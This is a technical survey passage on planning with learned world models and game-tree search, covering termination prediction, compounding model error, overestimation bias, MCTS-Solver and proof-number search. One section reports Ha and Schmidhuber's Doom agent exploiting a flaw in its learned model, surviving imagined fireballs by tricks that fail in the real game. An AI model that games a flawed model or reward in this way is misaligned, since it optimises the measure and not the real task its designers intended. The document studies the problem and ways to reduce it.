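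Researchers can give terminal steps more weight in training, but this inflates the predicted probability of termination. With a weight of 100, a predictor will output about 9% for a step whose true chance of ending the episode is 0.1%. A planner that uses these probabilities without correcting them will avoid many safe actions.

Giving all endings extra weight also does little for a rare kind of ending. If games last 80 plies and one ending in 1,000 is of that kind, it makes up one position in 80,000. A model could recognise 99.9% of all endings and still miss this kind every time.

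### Chess models that have to declare the end

Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, measured such a gap. They trained 24 language-model-style networks to continue chess games written as lists of moves. The networks were never given a board. Each training game had an end marker after its last move.

The researchers tested the networks on 10,000 new games that ended in checkmate and 1,000 that ended in stalemate. A network passed a game only if it predicted the end marker after the final move and nowhere earlier. The table shows results for the networks trained with the standard objective of predicting the next item in the list.

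| Training games | Games that ended under the rules | Legal moves | Endings identified |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 million random | 100% | 99.86% | 68.1% |
| 8 million by Stockfish | 100% | 99.77% | 25.1% |
| 16 million by people online | 30% | 99.85% | 31.2% |
| 500,000 random | 100% | 96.34% | 18.7% |
| 500,000 of high quality | 6% | 96.40% | 3.9% |

The 24 networks made legal moves between 94.65% and 99.98% of the time, but identified between 0% and 76% of endings. Premature endings in the training data explain some of the failures. In most of the human games, a player resigned, ran out of time or agreed to a draw, so the end marker often followed a position in which play could have continued. But every game in the Stockfish set continued until the rules ended it, and the network trained on that set still succeeded on only a quarter of the test games.

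The test is strict, which makes the results look worse than a count of missed checkmates would. In a game of 70 plies, a network with a 1% chance of a false alarm at each ply would fail about half the time even if it recognised every checkmate. The pass rates don't distinguish false alarms from missed endings.

In one experiment, an opponent chose whichever legal move made the network most likely to produce an invalid continuation. The standard network trained on 10 million random games falsely predicted the end of the game in 50% of 1,000 games and produced an illegal move in 45%. Illegal moves were the main problem in most of the other networks.

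Some networks were also trained to output the position of every piece. The one trained this way on the online games output the positions almost perfectly, yet passed the ending test on only 33% of games. Balogh and Jelasity found that the part of the network's internal state used to output the board was nearly independent of the part used to predict the next move. So a model may contain the information that a game is over without using it to predict what happens next.

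These networks predicted moves without searching. *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (Schultz, Adamek and colleagues, 2024) used a similar model inside Monte Carlo tree search. The 2.7-billion-parameter model takes a position as text and lists legal moves with their chances of winning. If the game is over, it has to state the result instead. In chess, the search relied on the model for the next position, the legal moves and the result, with no game engine to correct it.

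The system played very well, and 2,000 simulations per move raised its rating 340 points above that of the model alone. The model's legal moves and predicted positions were at least 99.5% accurate, even on randomly generated boards unlike any in real games. But the error analysis doesn't report separately how accurately the model recognised finished games. In Hex, a game of connecting opposite sides of a board, the model hadn't learned to track positions well enough, so a game engine supplied the moves, positions and endings.

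Schultz and colleagues' program gives a position a value of −∞ if it can't parse the model's output, so that the search avoids that position. This catches malformed output, but not a well-formed list of moves for a player who is already checkmated. It might also discard a real checkmate if the model's output there is malformed.

Another problem arose when the model was winning easily. The model sorts the chances of winning into 64 ranges, and in a completely won position, many moves fall into the top range. Some of these moves bring checkmate no closer, so a program that chooses by value alone may move its pieces around aimlessly. The researchers therefore also trained the model to predict which move Stockfish would choose.

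### An agent that learned to prevent imagined fireballs

A model can misjudge an ending that a search or a game reaches, but it can also fail to produce the ending at all, and an agent can learn to steer towards situations where this happens. David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber described such a case in *World Models* (2018).

Ha and Schmidhuber used a task based on the video game Doom, in which the player has to dodge fireballs that monsters throw from across a room. The score is how long the player survives. They recorded games played at random and trained a model to predict the next compressed image and whether the player would die. They then trained an agent entirely inside this model and tested it in the real game.

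In some versions, the agent found movements that stopped the imagined monsters from ever completing a fireball. Sometimes a fireball began to form and the agent's movements made it disappear. The agent survived for a very long time inside the model but did badly in the real game, where the same movements did not stop the monsters' fireballs.

Better detection of death wouldn't have solved this, because the model had already left out the fireball that would have caused the death. Training rewarded every movement that lengthened the imagined game, so the agent could find even a rare flaw in the model and then exploit it all the time.

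Ha and Schmidhuber countered this by making the model's predictions more random. The imagined monsters threw fireballs less predictably, and the agent could no longer rely on one trick to stop them. Its scores fell inside the model but improved in the real game. Too much randomness made the imagined game so hard that the agent learned little from it, so the researchers had to find a suitable level by testing agents in the real game.

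## Why do scores for imagined futures become less reliable with depth?

Scores for imagined futures become less reliable with depth for three reasons. Errors in the predicted states build up from step to step. The planner picks the plan with the highest score, and that score is often high because of an error. There are also so many possible long plans that the planner may not sample any of the few that work. A more accurate model helps with the first two problems but not the third.

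### How prediction errors grow

To look several steps ahead, a model takes each state it has predicted as the input for its next prediction, so an early error affects everything after it. Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, derived a limit on this growth. Suppose that the model's one-step predictions are never off by more than $\Delta$, and that a single step leaves any two states at most $K$ times as far apart as they were before. ($K$ is known as the Lipschitz constant.) After $n$ steps, the error $\delta_n$ consists of the previous error, stretched by at most $K$, and a new error of at most $\Delta$. So $\delta_n \le K\delta_{n-1} + \Delta$, which gives

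$$\delta_n \le \Delta\,(1 + K + K^2 + \dots + K^{n-1}).$$

The bound holds for the $K$ of the model or of the real environment, whichever is smaller.

With a one-step error of 0.01 and a growth factor of 1.1, the error is at most 0.06 after 5 steps and 0.57 after 20. With a growth factor of 1, these bounds are 0.05 and 0.20, and with 1.3 they are 0.09 and 6.3. Suppose a robot plans a route that passes 0.3 units from a stairwell. With a growth factor of 1.1, the bound stays below 0.3 for 14 steps, so prediction error alone can't put the robot over the edge in that time. After 14 steps, the bound no longer rules this out. Asadi and colleagues show that errors can reach the bound if the environment is deterministic and linear. In other environments, they may stay well below it.

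*A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes compounding error that grows with the square of the horizon as a major issue. Error can grow this way when one wrong step makes every later step wrong too. If each step has a 1% chance of sending the imagined future off course for good, a 5-step plan contains about 0.15 wrong steps on average, and a plan four times as long contains about 2, roughly 13 times as many.

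Asadi and colleagues also bound the resulting error in the value of a state:

$$\frac{\gamma\,K_R\,\Delta}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma K)},$$

where $K_R$ is the most the reward can change per unit of distance between states. The formula requires $\gamma K$ to be below 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, $K = 1.1$, $K_R = 1$ and the same one-step error of 0.01, the value can be off by up to 9. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no value can exceed 10, so this is hardly a limit at all.

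Both formulas rest on assumptions that fit decisive outcomes poorly. Suppose a cup can be in either of two positions, 0.01 apart, on either side of the point where it tips off a table. One step later, the cup from the first position is still on the table, and the cup from the second is on the floor, 1 unit away. A model with a growth factor of 1.1 predicts next positions at most 0.011 apart, so it must be wrong by at least 0.49 in one of the two cases. The one-step error $\Delta$ covers the worst state and action, so it is at least 0.49 however accurate the model is elsewhere. If the fall also lowers the reward by 10, the reward changes by that much over a tiny distance, which makes $K_R$ very large.

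Asadi and colleagues recommend limiting the model's growth factor during training, which they report improves results. But a model smoothed this way gets the outcome wrong at the edge of a table, where a small difference in position determines whether an object falls.

### Actions the agent would not normally take

A model can also be much less accurate for some plans than for others of the same length. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) studies MuZero agents trained on Cart Pole (moving a cart to balance a pole), a deterministic version of Lunar Lander, and Breakout. It compares the total reward each agent's model predicted for a sequence of actions with the total reward the real environment gave.

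For actions the agent would choose, the error was close to zero over short horizons and grew steadily up to the longest horizon tested (ten steps in the first two tasks and five in Breakout). He et al. then evaluated every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and of four actions in the other tasks. In all three tasks and throughout training, the model's error was larger for sequences the agent was less likely to choose.

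The Cart Pole result probably reflects how well the model predicts when episodes end. In the standard version of the task, the agent earns one point per step until the pole falls or the cart leaves the track, so a wrong total usually means the model mispredicted whether or when the episode would end.

To see how these errors affect planning, He and colleagues ran tree search with the learned model and with the environment's real dynamics. They replaced the value network with random playouts so that the results would depend on the model, and ran each search with MuZero's policy prior and with a uniform prior, which favours no action. With the uniform prior, the learned model was of some use in Cart Pole but failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. The policy prior helped the learned model more than it helped the real dynamics in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, and the search's predictions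 in Cart Pole were more accurate with it.

Even with exact rules, a low policy prior can make the search miss the opponent's winning reply, but with a learned model it also keeps the search away from actions whose results the model predicts badly. A uniform prior would bring more neglected moves into the search, but the model's scores for those moves would be the least reliable. This may partly explain why Guei and colleagues saw MuZero play worse in Breakout and Ms. Pac-Man with thousands of simulations, since a larger search tries more of the unlikely actions.

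Even with the prior, planning with the learned model improved on the policy network much less than planning with the real dynamics did, and in Breakout it gave no improvement. These agents planned without their value networks, so the test understates how well MuZero normally plans. But He and colleagues also cite Hamrick and colleagues, who found that planning after training made little difference in most domains, even with a large search.

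### Why the best score is usually too high

Suppose a planner compares several equally good plans, and each score contains an independent, normally distributed error. On average, the highest score is about 1.5 standard deviations too high with 10 plans, 2.5 with 100 and 3.2 with 1,000. This overestimation bias occurs even though the individual scores are right on average.

The bias grows with depth because prediction errors add up. If each predicted reward is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.1, the total over 5 steps has a standard deviation of 0.22, and the highest-scoring of 1,000 plans scores 0.7 points too high. Over 20 steps, the standard deviation rises to 0.45 and the excess to 1.4 points.

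If the plans are equally good, the chosen one tends to fall short of its score, but the planner loses nothing by choosing it. The planner does worse when scores are less reliable for some plans than for others. Suppose 500 familiar plans are worth 10 points each, with a standard error of 0.1 in their scores, and 500 unfamiliar ones are worth 8, with a standard error of 1. The highest score will be about 10.3 among the familiar plans and about 11 among the unfamiliar ones, so the planner will usually choose a plan worth 8.

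Overlooked disasters can have a much larger effect. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 candidate plans are safe and earn 10 points. The other 100 take a shortcut that earns 12 points, then crash and lose 100. The model detects each crash with a probability of 99%, independently of the others. The probability that it misses at least one is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%. Any plan with a missed crash scores 12 and beats all the safe plans, so the planner crashes about 63% of the time. With ten times as many candidates, it almost always crashes.

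False alarms don't offset missed crashes, because if the model wrongly predicts a crash for a safe plan, the planner picks another safe one. The least realistic assumption in the example is that errors are independent, since a model is likely to treat similar shortcuts alike. If it either recognised all 100 crashes or missed all of them, the planner would crash only 1% of the time, regardless of the size of the search. Real models presumably fall between these two extremes.

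*Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (Pham and Bera, 2026) describes the same effect in a planner that gives each plan a predicted cost, which is lower when the predicted final state is closer to the goal. Both states are latent, meaning lists of numbers that a network computes from an image. In one attempt at Push-T, a task of pushing a T-shaped block into place, the planner found actions with a predicted cost of 4.40, compared with 4.75 for an expert's actions. The planner's largest action was 2.3 times the expert's largest, and its plan drifted away from the expert's as the predicted cost fell. This is a single example, and it compares actions, not their physical results.

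Pham and Bera address this by checking each plan in two ways. A second network estimates physical quantities from the predicted state, and a plan scores well only if these also match the goal. Their complete planner raised average success on four tasks from 77.5% to 94.8%. The planner also starts from actions suggested by a network trained on demonstrations and limits their size, so the second check accounts for only part of the improvement.

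### When no sampled plan works

Chang, Henaff and colleagues (2026), in *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, show that a planner can fail even if its model and value function are perfect. Their example is a chain of states with a reward at the end. In each state, one of $A$ actions leads to the next state and all the others lead to an absorbing state with no reward. The planner draws $m$ random sequences of $n$ actions and picks the best. The chance that at least one sequence stays on the chain is

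$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{A^n}\right)^m.$$

With 10 actions and 1,000 uniformly random samples, the probability of drawing the single successful action sequence at least once is 0.63 for a horizon of 3 and one in ten million for a horizon of 10. If every sample ends in the absorbing state, every plan scores zero, and the scores don't distinguish the right first action from the others.

A shorter search would solve the problem if the planner had an exact value function, because it would only have to try each of the ten actions once and compare the resulting states. Better sampling would also work. If a policy samples the right action 90% of the time, about 35% of its ten-step sequences stay on the chain. But a policy that samples it only 1% of the time does worse than random sampling.

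Looking only a few steps ahead keeps the number of possible plans manageable, but it makes the planner depend on the value function, which has errors of its own.

### Search with similar models helps one agent and harms another

Chang and colleagues next compared two agents for simulated robots, MR.Q and TD-MPC2, which have similar networks and training objectives. TD-MPC2 plans with its learned model. MR.Q trains a model only to learn useful features and chooses actions with a policy network. The researchers added TD-MPC2's planner, which looks three steps ahead, to MR.Q and removed it from TD-MPC2. They then measured how much the planner changed each agent's score.

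The table shows six of the 17 tasks. Model error is the mean squared error of the predicted states, in units of 0.00001.

| Task | MR.Q's model error | Effect of search on MR.Q | TD-MPC2's model error | Effect of search on TD-MPC2 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Hopper, stand | 2.5 | −28 | 21.2 | +236 |
| Dog, run | 3.5 | −208 | 12.5 | +23 |
| Humanoid, stand | 5.3 | −757 | 3.4 | +234 |
| HalfCheetah (Gym) | 5.4 | −8,395 | 15.9 | +6,502 |
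| Walker2d (Gym) | 2.5 | −5,870 | 3.3 | −1,963 |
| Ant (Gym) | 4.8 | +166 | 11.5 | −1,901 |

Search lowered MR.Q's score in 16 of the 17 tasks and raised TD-MPC2's in 12. Differences in model accuracy don't explain this. In the task where a simulated dog runs, for example, TD-MPC2's model had more than three times the error of MR.Q's, yet search helped TD-MPC2 and harmed MR.Q.

Chang and colleagues attribute the harm to overestimation by the value function. They train its estimate for an action to match the reward received plus the estimated value of the action the policy network would choose in the next state. If the policy network controls the robot, the robot will eventually try that next action, and a bad result will correct an estimate that was too high. If a planner controls the robot, the robot may never try it, so the error can remain and spread to the values of earlier states. Using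 the planner to choose the next action in training would avoid this mismatch, but each training update would require 256 searches.

The measurements fit this explanation. Adding search to MR.Q produced overestimates in nearly every task, with the smallest in Ant, the one task where search helped. TD-MPC2's overestimates were high in the five tasks where search harmed it. These results are correlational, but Chang and colleagues also tested the explanation by reducing the overestimation directly.

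### Taking the lowest of ten estimates

The new agent, MRS.Q, adds the planner to MR.Q and trains ten value functions instead of two. It uses the lowest of the ten estimates for a given state and action, both in training and when it scores plans.

If the ten value functions' errors were independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, all ten estimates would be too high for only one plan in 1,024. Scoring each plan by its lowest estimate would then give the highest-scoring of 1,000 equally good plans roughly the right score, instead of one that is 3.2 standard deviations too high. Using the lowest estimate also reduces the scores of unfamiliar plans the most, because the value functions disagree more about them. In practice, the ten functions learn from the same data, so their errors aren't independent. If that data doesn't contain a particular kind of crash, all ten can miss it.

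Chang and colleagues tested MRS.Q on more than 50 tasks. Higher scores are better, but the scales differ between benchmarks.

| Agent | Gym | DeepMind Control Suite | HumanoidBench, no hands | HumanoidBench, with hands |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MR.Q | 1.46 | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| MR.Q with search | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| TD-MPC2 | 0.41 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.22 |
| MRS.Q | 1.54 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.58 |

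MRS.Q avoids most of the harm that search did to MR.Q, but whether it outperforms MR.Q without search depends on the benchmark. On Gym, its lead is within the margin of error, and on the Control Suite it does slightly worse. It does clearly better on HumanoidBench, where a humanoid robot has many joints to control.

MRS.Q differs from MR.Q in other ways, so the most direct evidence for the remedy comes from changing only the number of value functions. Reducing the number from ten to two lowered MRS.Q's score by 0.63 on Gym and by 0.40 on HumanoidBench with hands, but by only 0.04 on the Control Suite. Scoring plans with the average of the ten instead of the minimum, while still using the minimum in training, lowered the Gym score by 0.33. Giving TD-MPC2 the minimum over ten value functions raised its average score on all four benchmarks, though the gain on Gym could be due to chance.

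Chang and colleagues suggest that the minimum matters most in complex tasks where episodes can end early. Episodes in the Control Suite never end early. Their Gym results for TD-MPC2 show a similar pattern. Search harmed it in the four tasks where an episode ends if the robot falls or gets into a similarly bad position, and helped it in HalfCheetah, where episodes can't end that way. This would make sense if value functions are most often too optimistic about states just before a fall. But these are only five tasks, and search harmed MR.Q most in HalfCheetah, which doesn't fit the pattern.

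The planner in MRS.Q also rounds the predicted probability that an episode ends to 0 or 1, which can hide a risk of failure. If a robot has a 40% chance of falling at each of three steps, it has only a 22% chance of staying upright through all three, but the planner scores the plan as if the robot were certain to stay upright. Chang and colleagues gave predicting termination ten times more weight in training than MR.Q does, because accurate values depend on it, but they didn't measure the effect of that change separately.

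### What happens with a perfect model?

In 2026, two other groups tested how much the learned model matters by replacing it with the real simulator. Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026), in *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, used 16 simulated manipulation tasks that take an expert 16 to 53 steps. Their planner imagines five steps and picks the plan that comes closest to a target. Gao, Han and colleagues (2026), in *IMWM*, used two tasks: Two-Room, where the agent must reach a goal through a doorway, and OGBench-Cube, where a robot arm moves a block.

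Singh (2026), in *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, kept the learned model in Two-Room but changed the score. The original planner minimises the distance between the predicted state and the goal in latent space. Singh replaced this distance with a network trained on pairs of frames from recorded episodes to estimate how many steps apart two states are.

| Study | Change to the planner | Success before | Success after |
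|---|---|---:|---:|
| Alrasheed and colleagues | Real simulator, target 20 steps ahead | 40% | 41% |
| Alrasheed and colleagues | Imagines 30 steps instead of 5, with the same computation | 30% | 47% |
| Alrasheed and colleagues | Expert subgoals 5 steps ahead instead of the final goal | 30% | 76% |
| Gao and colleagues | Real dynamics, Two-Room | 87.7% | 85.5% |
| Gao and colleagues | Real dynamics, OGBench-Cube | 66.2% | 76.8% |
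| Gao and colleagues | Guidance from demonstrations, OGBench-Cube | 66.2% | 94.7% |
| Singh | Estimated number of steps as the score, goal 100 steps away | 26% | 98% |

Perfect predictions made little difference in two of the three comparisons, while changing the score, the target or the sampling helped a lot. In the study by Alrasheed and colleagues, planning with the real simulator succeeded 92% of the time when the target was five steps ahead. When the target was 20 steps ahead, none of the imagined futures could reach it, and being closer to it after five steps wasn't a good sign of being on the right path, since a robot may have to move its gripper away from the target to pick something up. Making the learned predictor 81 times larger didn't help either.

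Singh found a similar fault in the latent distance. It rose with the real distance at first, levelled off at about 80 units and fell slightly after about 120, so the planner could improve its score by moving away from a distant goal. In 26 of 37 failed attempts, the agent finished further from the goal than it had started. The model's predictions, however, remained fairly accurate for 75 steps, three times the planner's horizon.

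Models that predict better can plan worse. Among the four trained models that Singh compared, the one with the largest known one-step error reached 80% of the distant goals with the original score, while the one with the smallest reached 26%. In *VPFlow*, Hu and Xu (2026) trained a model only to predict how soon the agent would reach a goal. It predicted states far less accurately than a model trained to do so, but it planned better. Adding state prediction to its training lowered its success rate.

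Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ATM*, propose another explanation. They tested whether a network could infer the agent's action from the change in the latent state. The network's performance on real transitions was a better indicator of a model's planning success than the model's prediction loss. A model's predicted states can also encode actions differently from real transitions, so imagined plans may look clearly different from each other even when the differences mean little.

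### Where the explanations conflict

Gao and colleagues attribute the planning failures to sampling. In 127 of 139 failed OGBench-Cube episodes and 86 of 87 failed Two-Room episodes, neither of the two searches they recorded contained a candidate that reached the goal. But when a search did contain successful candidates, they made up about 93–95% of all its candidates. Random plans are unlikely to succeed that often, so these figures probably describe candidates late in the search, after the planner had repeatedly fitted new samples to the best earlier ones. In that case, inaccurate scores could have steered the samples away from the goal before the researchers counted them. That would bring their result closer to that of Singh, who used the same task and the same kind of model.

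The studies also differ in planning horizon. Chang and colleagues plan three steps ahead, while Alrasheed and colleagues got better results from 30 steps than from five, despite the additional prediction errors. The difference is probably due to how they score the end of the plan. A value function learned from rewards can give a useful score to a state far from the goal, so a short search is enough. With a plain distance, the search has to get near the target before the score is very useful.

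The strongest evidence that the model itself matters comes from He and colleagues, who found that planning improved substantially when the search used the real dynamics instead of the learned model. Their searches ran for up to 128 steps and often tried actions the agent wouldn't normally take, which is where a learned model should do worst. Gao and colleagues' model predicts only five blocks of actions at a time, so a perfect simulator should help less.

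Prediction errors also limited Singh's remedy. With the model released by the method's original developers, the agent reached only 34% of distant goals using the learned score. That model's predicted states differed more from real ones, and the score worked poorly on them even after he included predicted states in its training. With a simpler score that estimates the agent's position, the agent reached 70%. His study covers one environment, with each model trained only once, so it can't show how common the problem is.

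### Missed goals and missed catastrophes

Most of these studies count how often an agent reaches a goal in time. An agent that fails has usually wandered off or got stuck, and the score doesn't show whether it broke something on the way.

Better predictions can't help a planner that never samples a successful plan, but they can stop it from choosing a fatal one. In the example with the shortcuts, a perfect model would reduce the risk of a crash from 63% to zero, provided the crash lies within the planning horizon. So better models could still do a lot to prevent catastrophes, even though perfect simulators bring only small gains in goal-reaching tasks. The exception is a situation like Chang and colleagues' chain, in which nearly every plan ends badly and the planner has to sample one of the few that don't.

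Training on goals alone can also leave out dead ends. Hu and Xu's model learns from pairs of states in which the second came later in the same recording, so none of its training examples shows a goal that has become unreachable. Singh's score has the same gap because each of its training pairs also comes from a single episode. Both methods might give a state just after an irreversible mistake nearly the same score as the state just before it.

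The nearest thing to a catastrophe in these experiments is a fall in some of the Gym tasks, which ends the episode so that the agent loses all further rewards. Even for these tasks, Chang and colleagues report average scores and not the number of falls, so a higher score could come from faster walking or fewer falls.

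## How can a search prove an outcome instead of averaging it?

Standard Monte Carlo tree search averages a checkmate with uncertain estimates, even though its result is certain under exact rules. A program can instead use the checkmate to work out which earlier positions are certain wins or losses. MCTS-Solver, the extension mentioned earlier as a remedy for shallow traps, does this during the search.

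In *Monte-Carlo Tree Search Solver*, Winands, Björnsson and Saito (2008) tested MCTS-Solver on Lines of Action, a board game that a player wins by connecting all their pieces into one group. As in chess, a single move can end the game abruptly. In one position, after five seconds, plain Monte Carlo search chose a capture that won 67.2% of its simulations but loses by force within eight plies. The right move forces a win within seven plies, yet it won only 48.2% of its simulations. Plain search took 60 seconds to find that move, while MCTS-Solver proved the win in less than a second.

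### How MCTS-Solver works

When the search tree reaches a finished game, MCTS-Solver stores the result as plus or minus infinity, which marks it as proven. Ordinary playouts still count as +1, 0 or −1.

The program then passes the proof back to the previous position. If the player to move has one move that leads to a proven win, the position is a proven win for that player. It is a proven loss only if every legal move loses. If some moves lose and others are still unproven, the program records an ordinary −1 for the simulation and updates the average as usual.

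In the earlier example of a tempting move that loses to only one of 30 replies, plain UCT has to give that reply more than 8.3% of the visits before it rejects the move. MCTS-Solver needs to visit the reply only once, because one winning reply proves that the move loses. Often it needs no visit at all, since it checks each new position at the edge of the tree for an immediate win before searching further.

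Longer traps still take a lot of work to prove. If every position has 30 legal moves and no defence loses faster than the others, a complete proof contains 30 checkmates for a level-3 trap, 900 for level 5 and 27,000 for level 7.

MCTS-Solver also changes selection. Once a position has at least 50 visits, the search stops selecting moves it has proven to lose. This helps with long proofs because the search must then try the remaining defences, even those with a low policy prior. It doesn't help when the opponent's winning reply has a low prior, because the search can keep visiting the opponent's other moves, which it hasn't proven to lose.

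Until a position has been visited 50 times, the program picks moves using statistics from expert games and can still select a proven loss, which then counts as −1. Winands and colleagues chose this compromise because the averages can mislead both when the search ignores lost moves and when it keeps selecting them. For example, a player might have two losing moves and a third worth 0.4 in one position, and moves worth 0.3, 0.4 and 0.4 in another. Without the lost moves, the first position averages 0.4 and the second 0.37, so the riskier position looks better. But if the search keeps selecting the lost moves, the first position can look worse than one in which all three moves are worth −0.1.

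With five seconds per move, MCTS-Solver scored 65% in 1,000 games against plain Monte Carlo search. The researchers also tested both programs against three versions of MIA, the leading Lines of Action program at the time. MCTS-Solver raised the score from 58.6% to 69.2% against the oldest version, from 39.4% to 54.4% against the next and from 7.0% to 11.6% against the newest. The versions differed only in their evaluation functions, so proofs evidently didn't make up for weaker evaluation of ordinary positions.

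### Proving draws

Winands and colleagues ignored proven draws, which are rare in Lines of Action. Cazenave and Saffidine, in *Score Bounded Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, added them by storing two bounds for each position: the score the program can already guarantee and the highest score it can still reach. If a loss counts as 0, a draw as 0.5 and a win as 1, the bounds start at 0 and 1, and both become 0.5 when the game ends in a draw. Each bound is the highest among the available moves when the program is to move, and the lowest when the opponent is to move.

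The search can drop a move whose upper bound is no better than what another move already guarantees. Suppose the program has one move that secures a draw, and the opponent can answer a second move with a draw. The second move can't improve on the first, so the search can skip all the other replies to it.

Cazenave and Saffidine tested this on seki, a local standoff in Go in which neither player can safely attack. In one problem, a version of MCTS-Solver needed about 541,000 playouts to prove the draw. Adding the bounds cut this to about 107,000, and steering the search towards moves with high upper bounds cut it to about 9,200. The search with bounds solved Connect Four on a 4×4 board in about 386,000 playouts, while the search without them hadn't finished after five million. The advantage was smaller in actual play. On the full-sized Connect Four board, the program with bounds scored 57%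 in 200 games against the one without.

### Adding short minimax searches

MCTS-Solver can prove an outcome only if its simulations happen to reach it. In *MCTS-Minimax Hybrids*, Baier and Winands therefore added minimax searches a few plies deep, which used no evaluation function and checked only for finished games.

The researchers tried these searches in three places. The first version searches before every move of a playout, to take forced wins and avoid forced losses. The second searches below a position in the tree once that position has had a set number of visits. The third searches only when a proof has stalled because the program has proved a loss for some of a player's moves but not for the rest.

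The table shows how often the best setting of each version beat MCTS-Solver with random playouts, at one second per move. Catch the Lion is a shogi variant played on a 3×4 board.

| Game | In playouts | In the tree | When a proof stalls |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Catch the Lion | 94.8% | 76.8% | 73.1% |
| Breakthrough, 6×6 | 30.8% | 67.3% | 60.6% |
| Connect Four | 72.1% | 53.6% | 49.9% |
| Othello | 43.7% | 50.8% | 49.2% |

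Catch the Lion had the most shallow traps per position, followed by Breakthrough and Connect Four. Othello had almost none until the board was nearly full. The gains in the last two columns follow the same order, which is good evidence that the short searches help by finding traps.

Searching during playouts did badly in Breakthrough because it took too much time. Even a one-ply search cut the simulation rate to about 16% of normal, and a two-ply search cut it to about 2%. When their opponent ran the same number of simulations, the one-ply version won 67.6% of games and the two-ply version won 83.2%. Baier and Winands note that a more efficient implementation might do better, and Lanctot and colleagues found that similar playouts helped in the same game.

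In Connect Four, one-ply searches in the playouts won only 36.3% of games, even with equal numbers of simulations. Baier and Winands suggest a possible explanation. Suppose a player has four moves, one of which wins, and after each of the other three the opponent has one winning reply out of three. Random playouts end in a win for the player 75% of the time. If the opponent in the playout always finds the winning reply but the player still picks the first move at random, this falls to 25%, even though the player can force a win. Detecting more terminal positions can therefore make an average less accurate.

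### Proof-number search

Proof-number search tries to prove a result with as little work as possible. For every position, it keeps a proof number, which is the smallest number of open positions at the edge of the tree that must turn out to be wins to prove a win. An open position counts as 1, a win as 0, and a loss or draw as infinity. When the attacker is to move, one winning move is enough, so the search takes the lowest proof number among the moves. When the defender is to move, the attacker needs a win against every move, so the search adds the proof numbers together. It also keeps a matching number for disproving the win.

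Suppose one attacking move leaves the defender 2 replies and another leaves 20. The moves' proof numbers are 2 and 20, so the search starts with the first move. If one of the two replies refutes the attack, that move's proof number becomes infinite and the search switches to the second move. The search therefore favours lines with few defences, such as a series of checks in chess, without using chess-specific knowledge.

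*Combining Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Proof-Number Search* (Doe, Winands and colleagues, 2022) used these numbers to steer Monte Carlo search. The method ranks a position's moves by how close they are to a proof and adds a bonus to the UCT formula for high-ranked moves. *Proof Number Based Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Kowalski, Doe and colleagues, 2023) extended the method and measured each part's contribution. The table shows win rates against plain Monte Carlo search at one second per move. The complete version also plays a proven winning move whenever it has one.

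| Game | Numbers computed but not used | Skipping proven positions | Steering the search | Complete version |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Lines of Action | 44.6% | 63.1% | 86.2% | 90.8% |
| MiniShogi | 31.3% | 40.9% | 55.5% | 65.8% |
| Knightthrough | 43.1% | 55.9% | 51.6% | 66.8% |
| Awari | 34.2% | 35.2% | 48.2% | 40.6% |

The first column shows the overhead of tracking proof numbers. In Lines of Action, steering the search towards likely proofs helped far more than skipping positions already proven, but the averages still mattered. With 1,000 simulations per move, a version that followed the proof numbers almost exclusively won 9 of 100 games, while one that combined them with the averages won 99.

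Awari, a form of Mancala, often ends in a draw, which the basic method counts as a failure to win. Kowalski and colleagues added a second set of numbers for proving at least a draw, and this raised the complete version's win rate to 46.4%. In Gomoku, which has 225 possible first moves, their implementation ran almost 20 times slower than plain search, so they excluded it from the main comparison.

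*Generalized Proof-Number Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Kowalski, Soemers and colleagues, 2025) combines proof numbers with score bounds and replaces the ranking with formulas that take less computation. The paper reports win rates of around 80% in 8 of 11 board games and above 60% in the other three. The best weight for the proof-number bonus varied greatly between games, so a program with one fixed weight may gain less.

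### Quiescence search and selective extensions

Minimax programs already back up exact results correctly, but their search depth is limited. Quiescence search and selective extensions let them search deeper in unstable positions.

At the depth limit, a quiescence search first evaluates the position as it stands. The player to move can accept that score or try a capture, and the opponent then has the same choice. In Shannon's half-finished exchange of queens, the search includes Black's recapture and returns an even score.

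Accepting the current score assumes that the player has a quiet move at least as good as doing nothing. A player in check may have no such move, so many programs search every legal escape from check instead.

A quiescence search stays small by following only captures. If each position has three captures, four extra plies add 120 positions, compared with about 838,000 if the search followed all 30 legal moves. Unlike MCTS-Solver, a quiescence search usually returns an estimate, because most of its lines stop at a calm position before the game ends.

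Selective extensions search important moves more deeply. A check extension doesn't count a check towards the depth limit, so a program can follow a mating attack well past its normal horizon. If the attacker has three checks to try each turn and the defender has two escapes, five rounds give 7,776 lines, compared with about 600 trillion if each player had 30 moves. The chess computer Deep Blue used singular extensions, which search a move more deeply if it is clearly better than every alternative. The program has to search the alternatives first to establish this.

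Every method so far takes time that the program could have used for ordinary search, and the tree methods also need memory. Cazenave (2020) points out in *Monte Carlo Game Solver* that MCTS-Solver revisits the same positions many times and has to store a large tree. He left the original proof-number search out of his experiments because it ran out of memory in complex games.

Cazenave instead used Monte Carlo search only to decide which moves an exact minimax search should try first. The combined search solved 5×5 Atarigo, a version of Go in which the first capture wins, in 13 seconds. A proof-number search designed to save memory took more than ten hours, and the same minimax search without the learned move order hadn't finished after a day. A bad move order would have slowed the search but couldn't have made the proof wrong, because the exact rules still determined how every line ended.

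### What if the terminal test is learned?

A proof can be wrong if it relies on a learned test for terminal positions. Adding MCTS-Solver's rules to a program like MuZero, which doesn't mark positions as finished, would require a model that predicts both whether the game has ended and who won.

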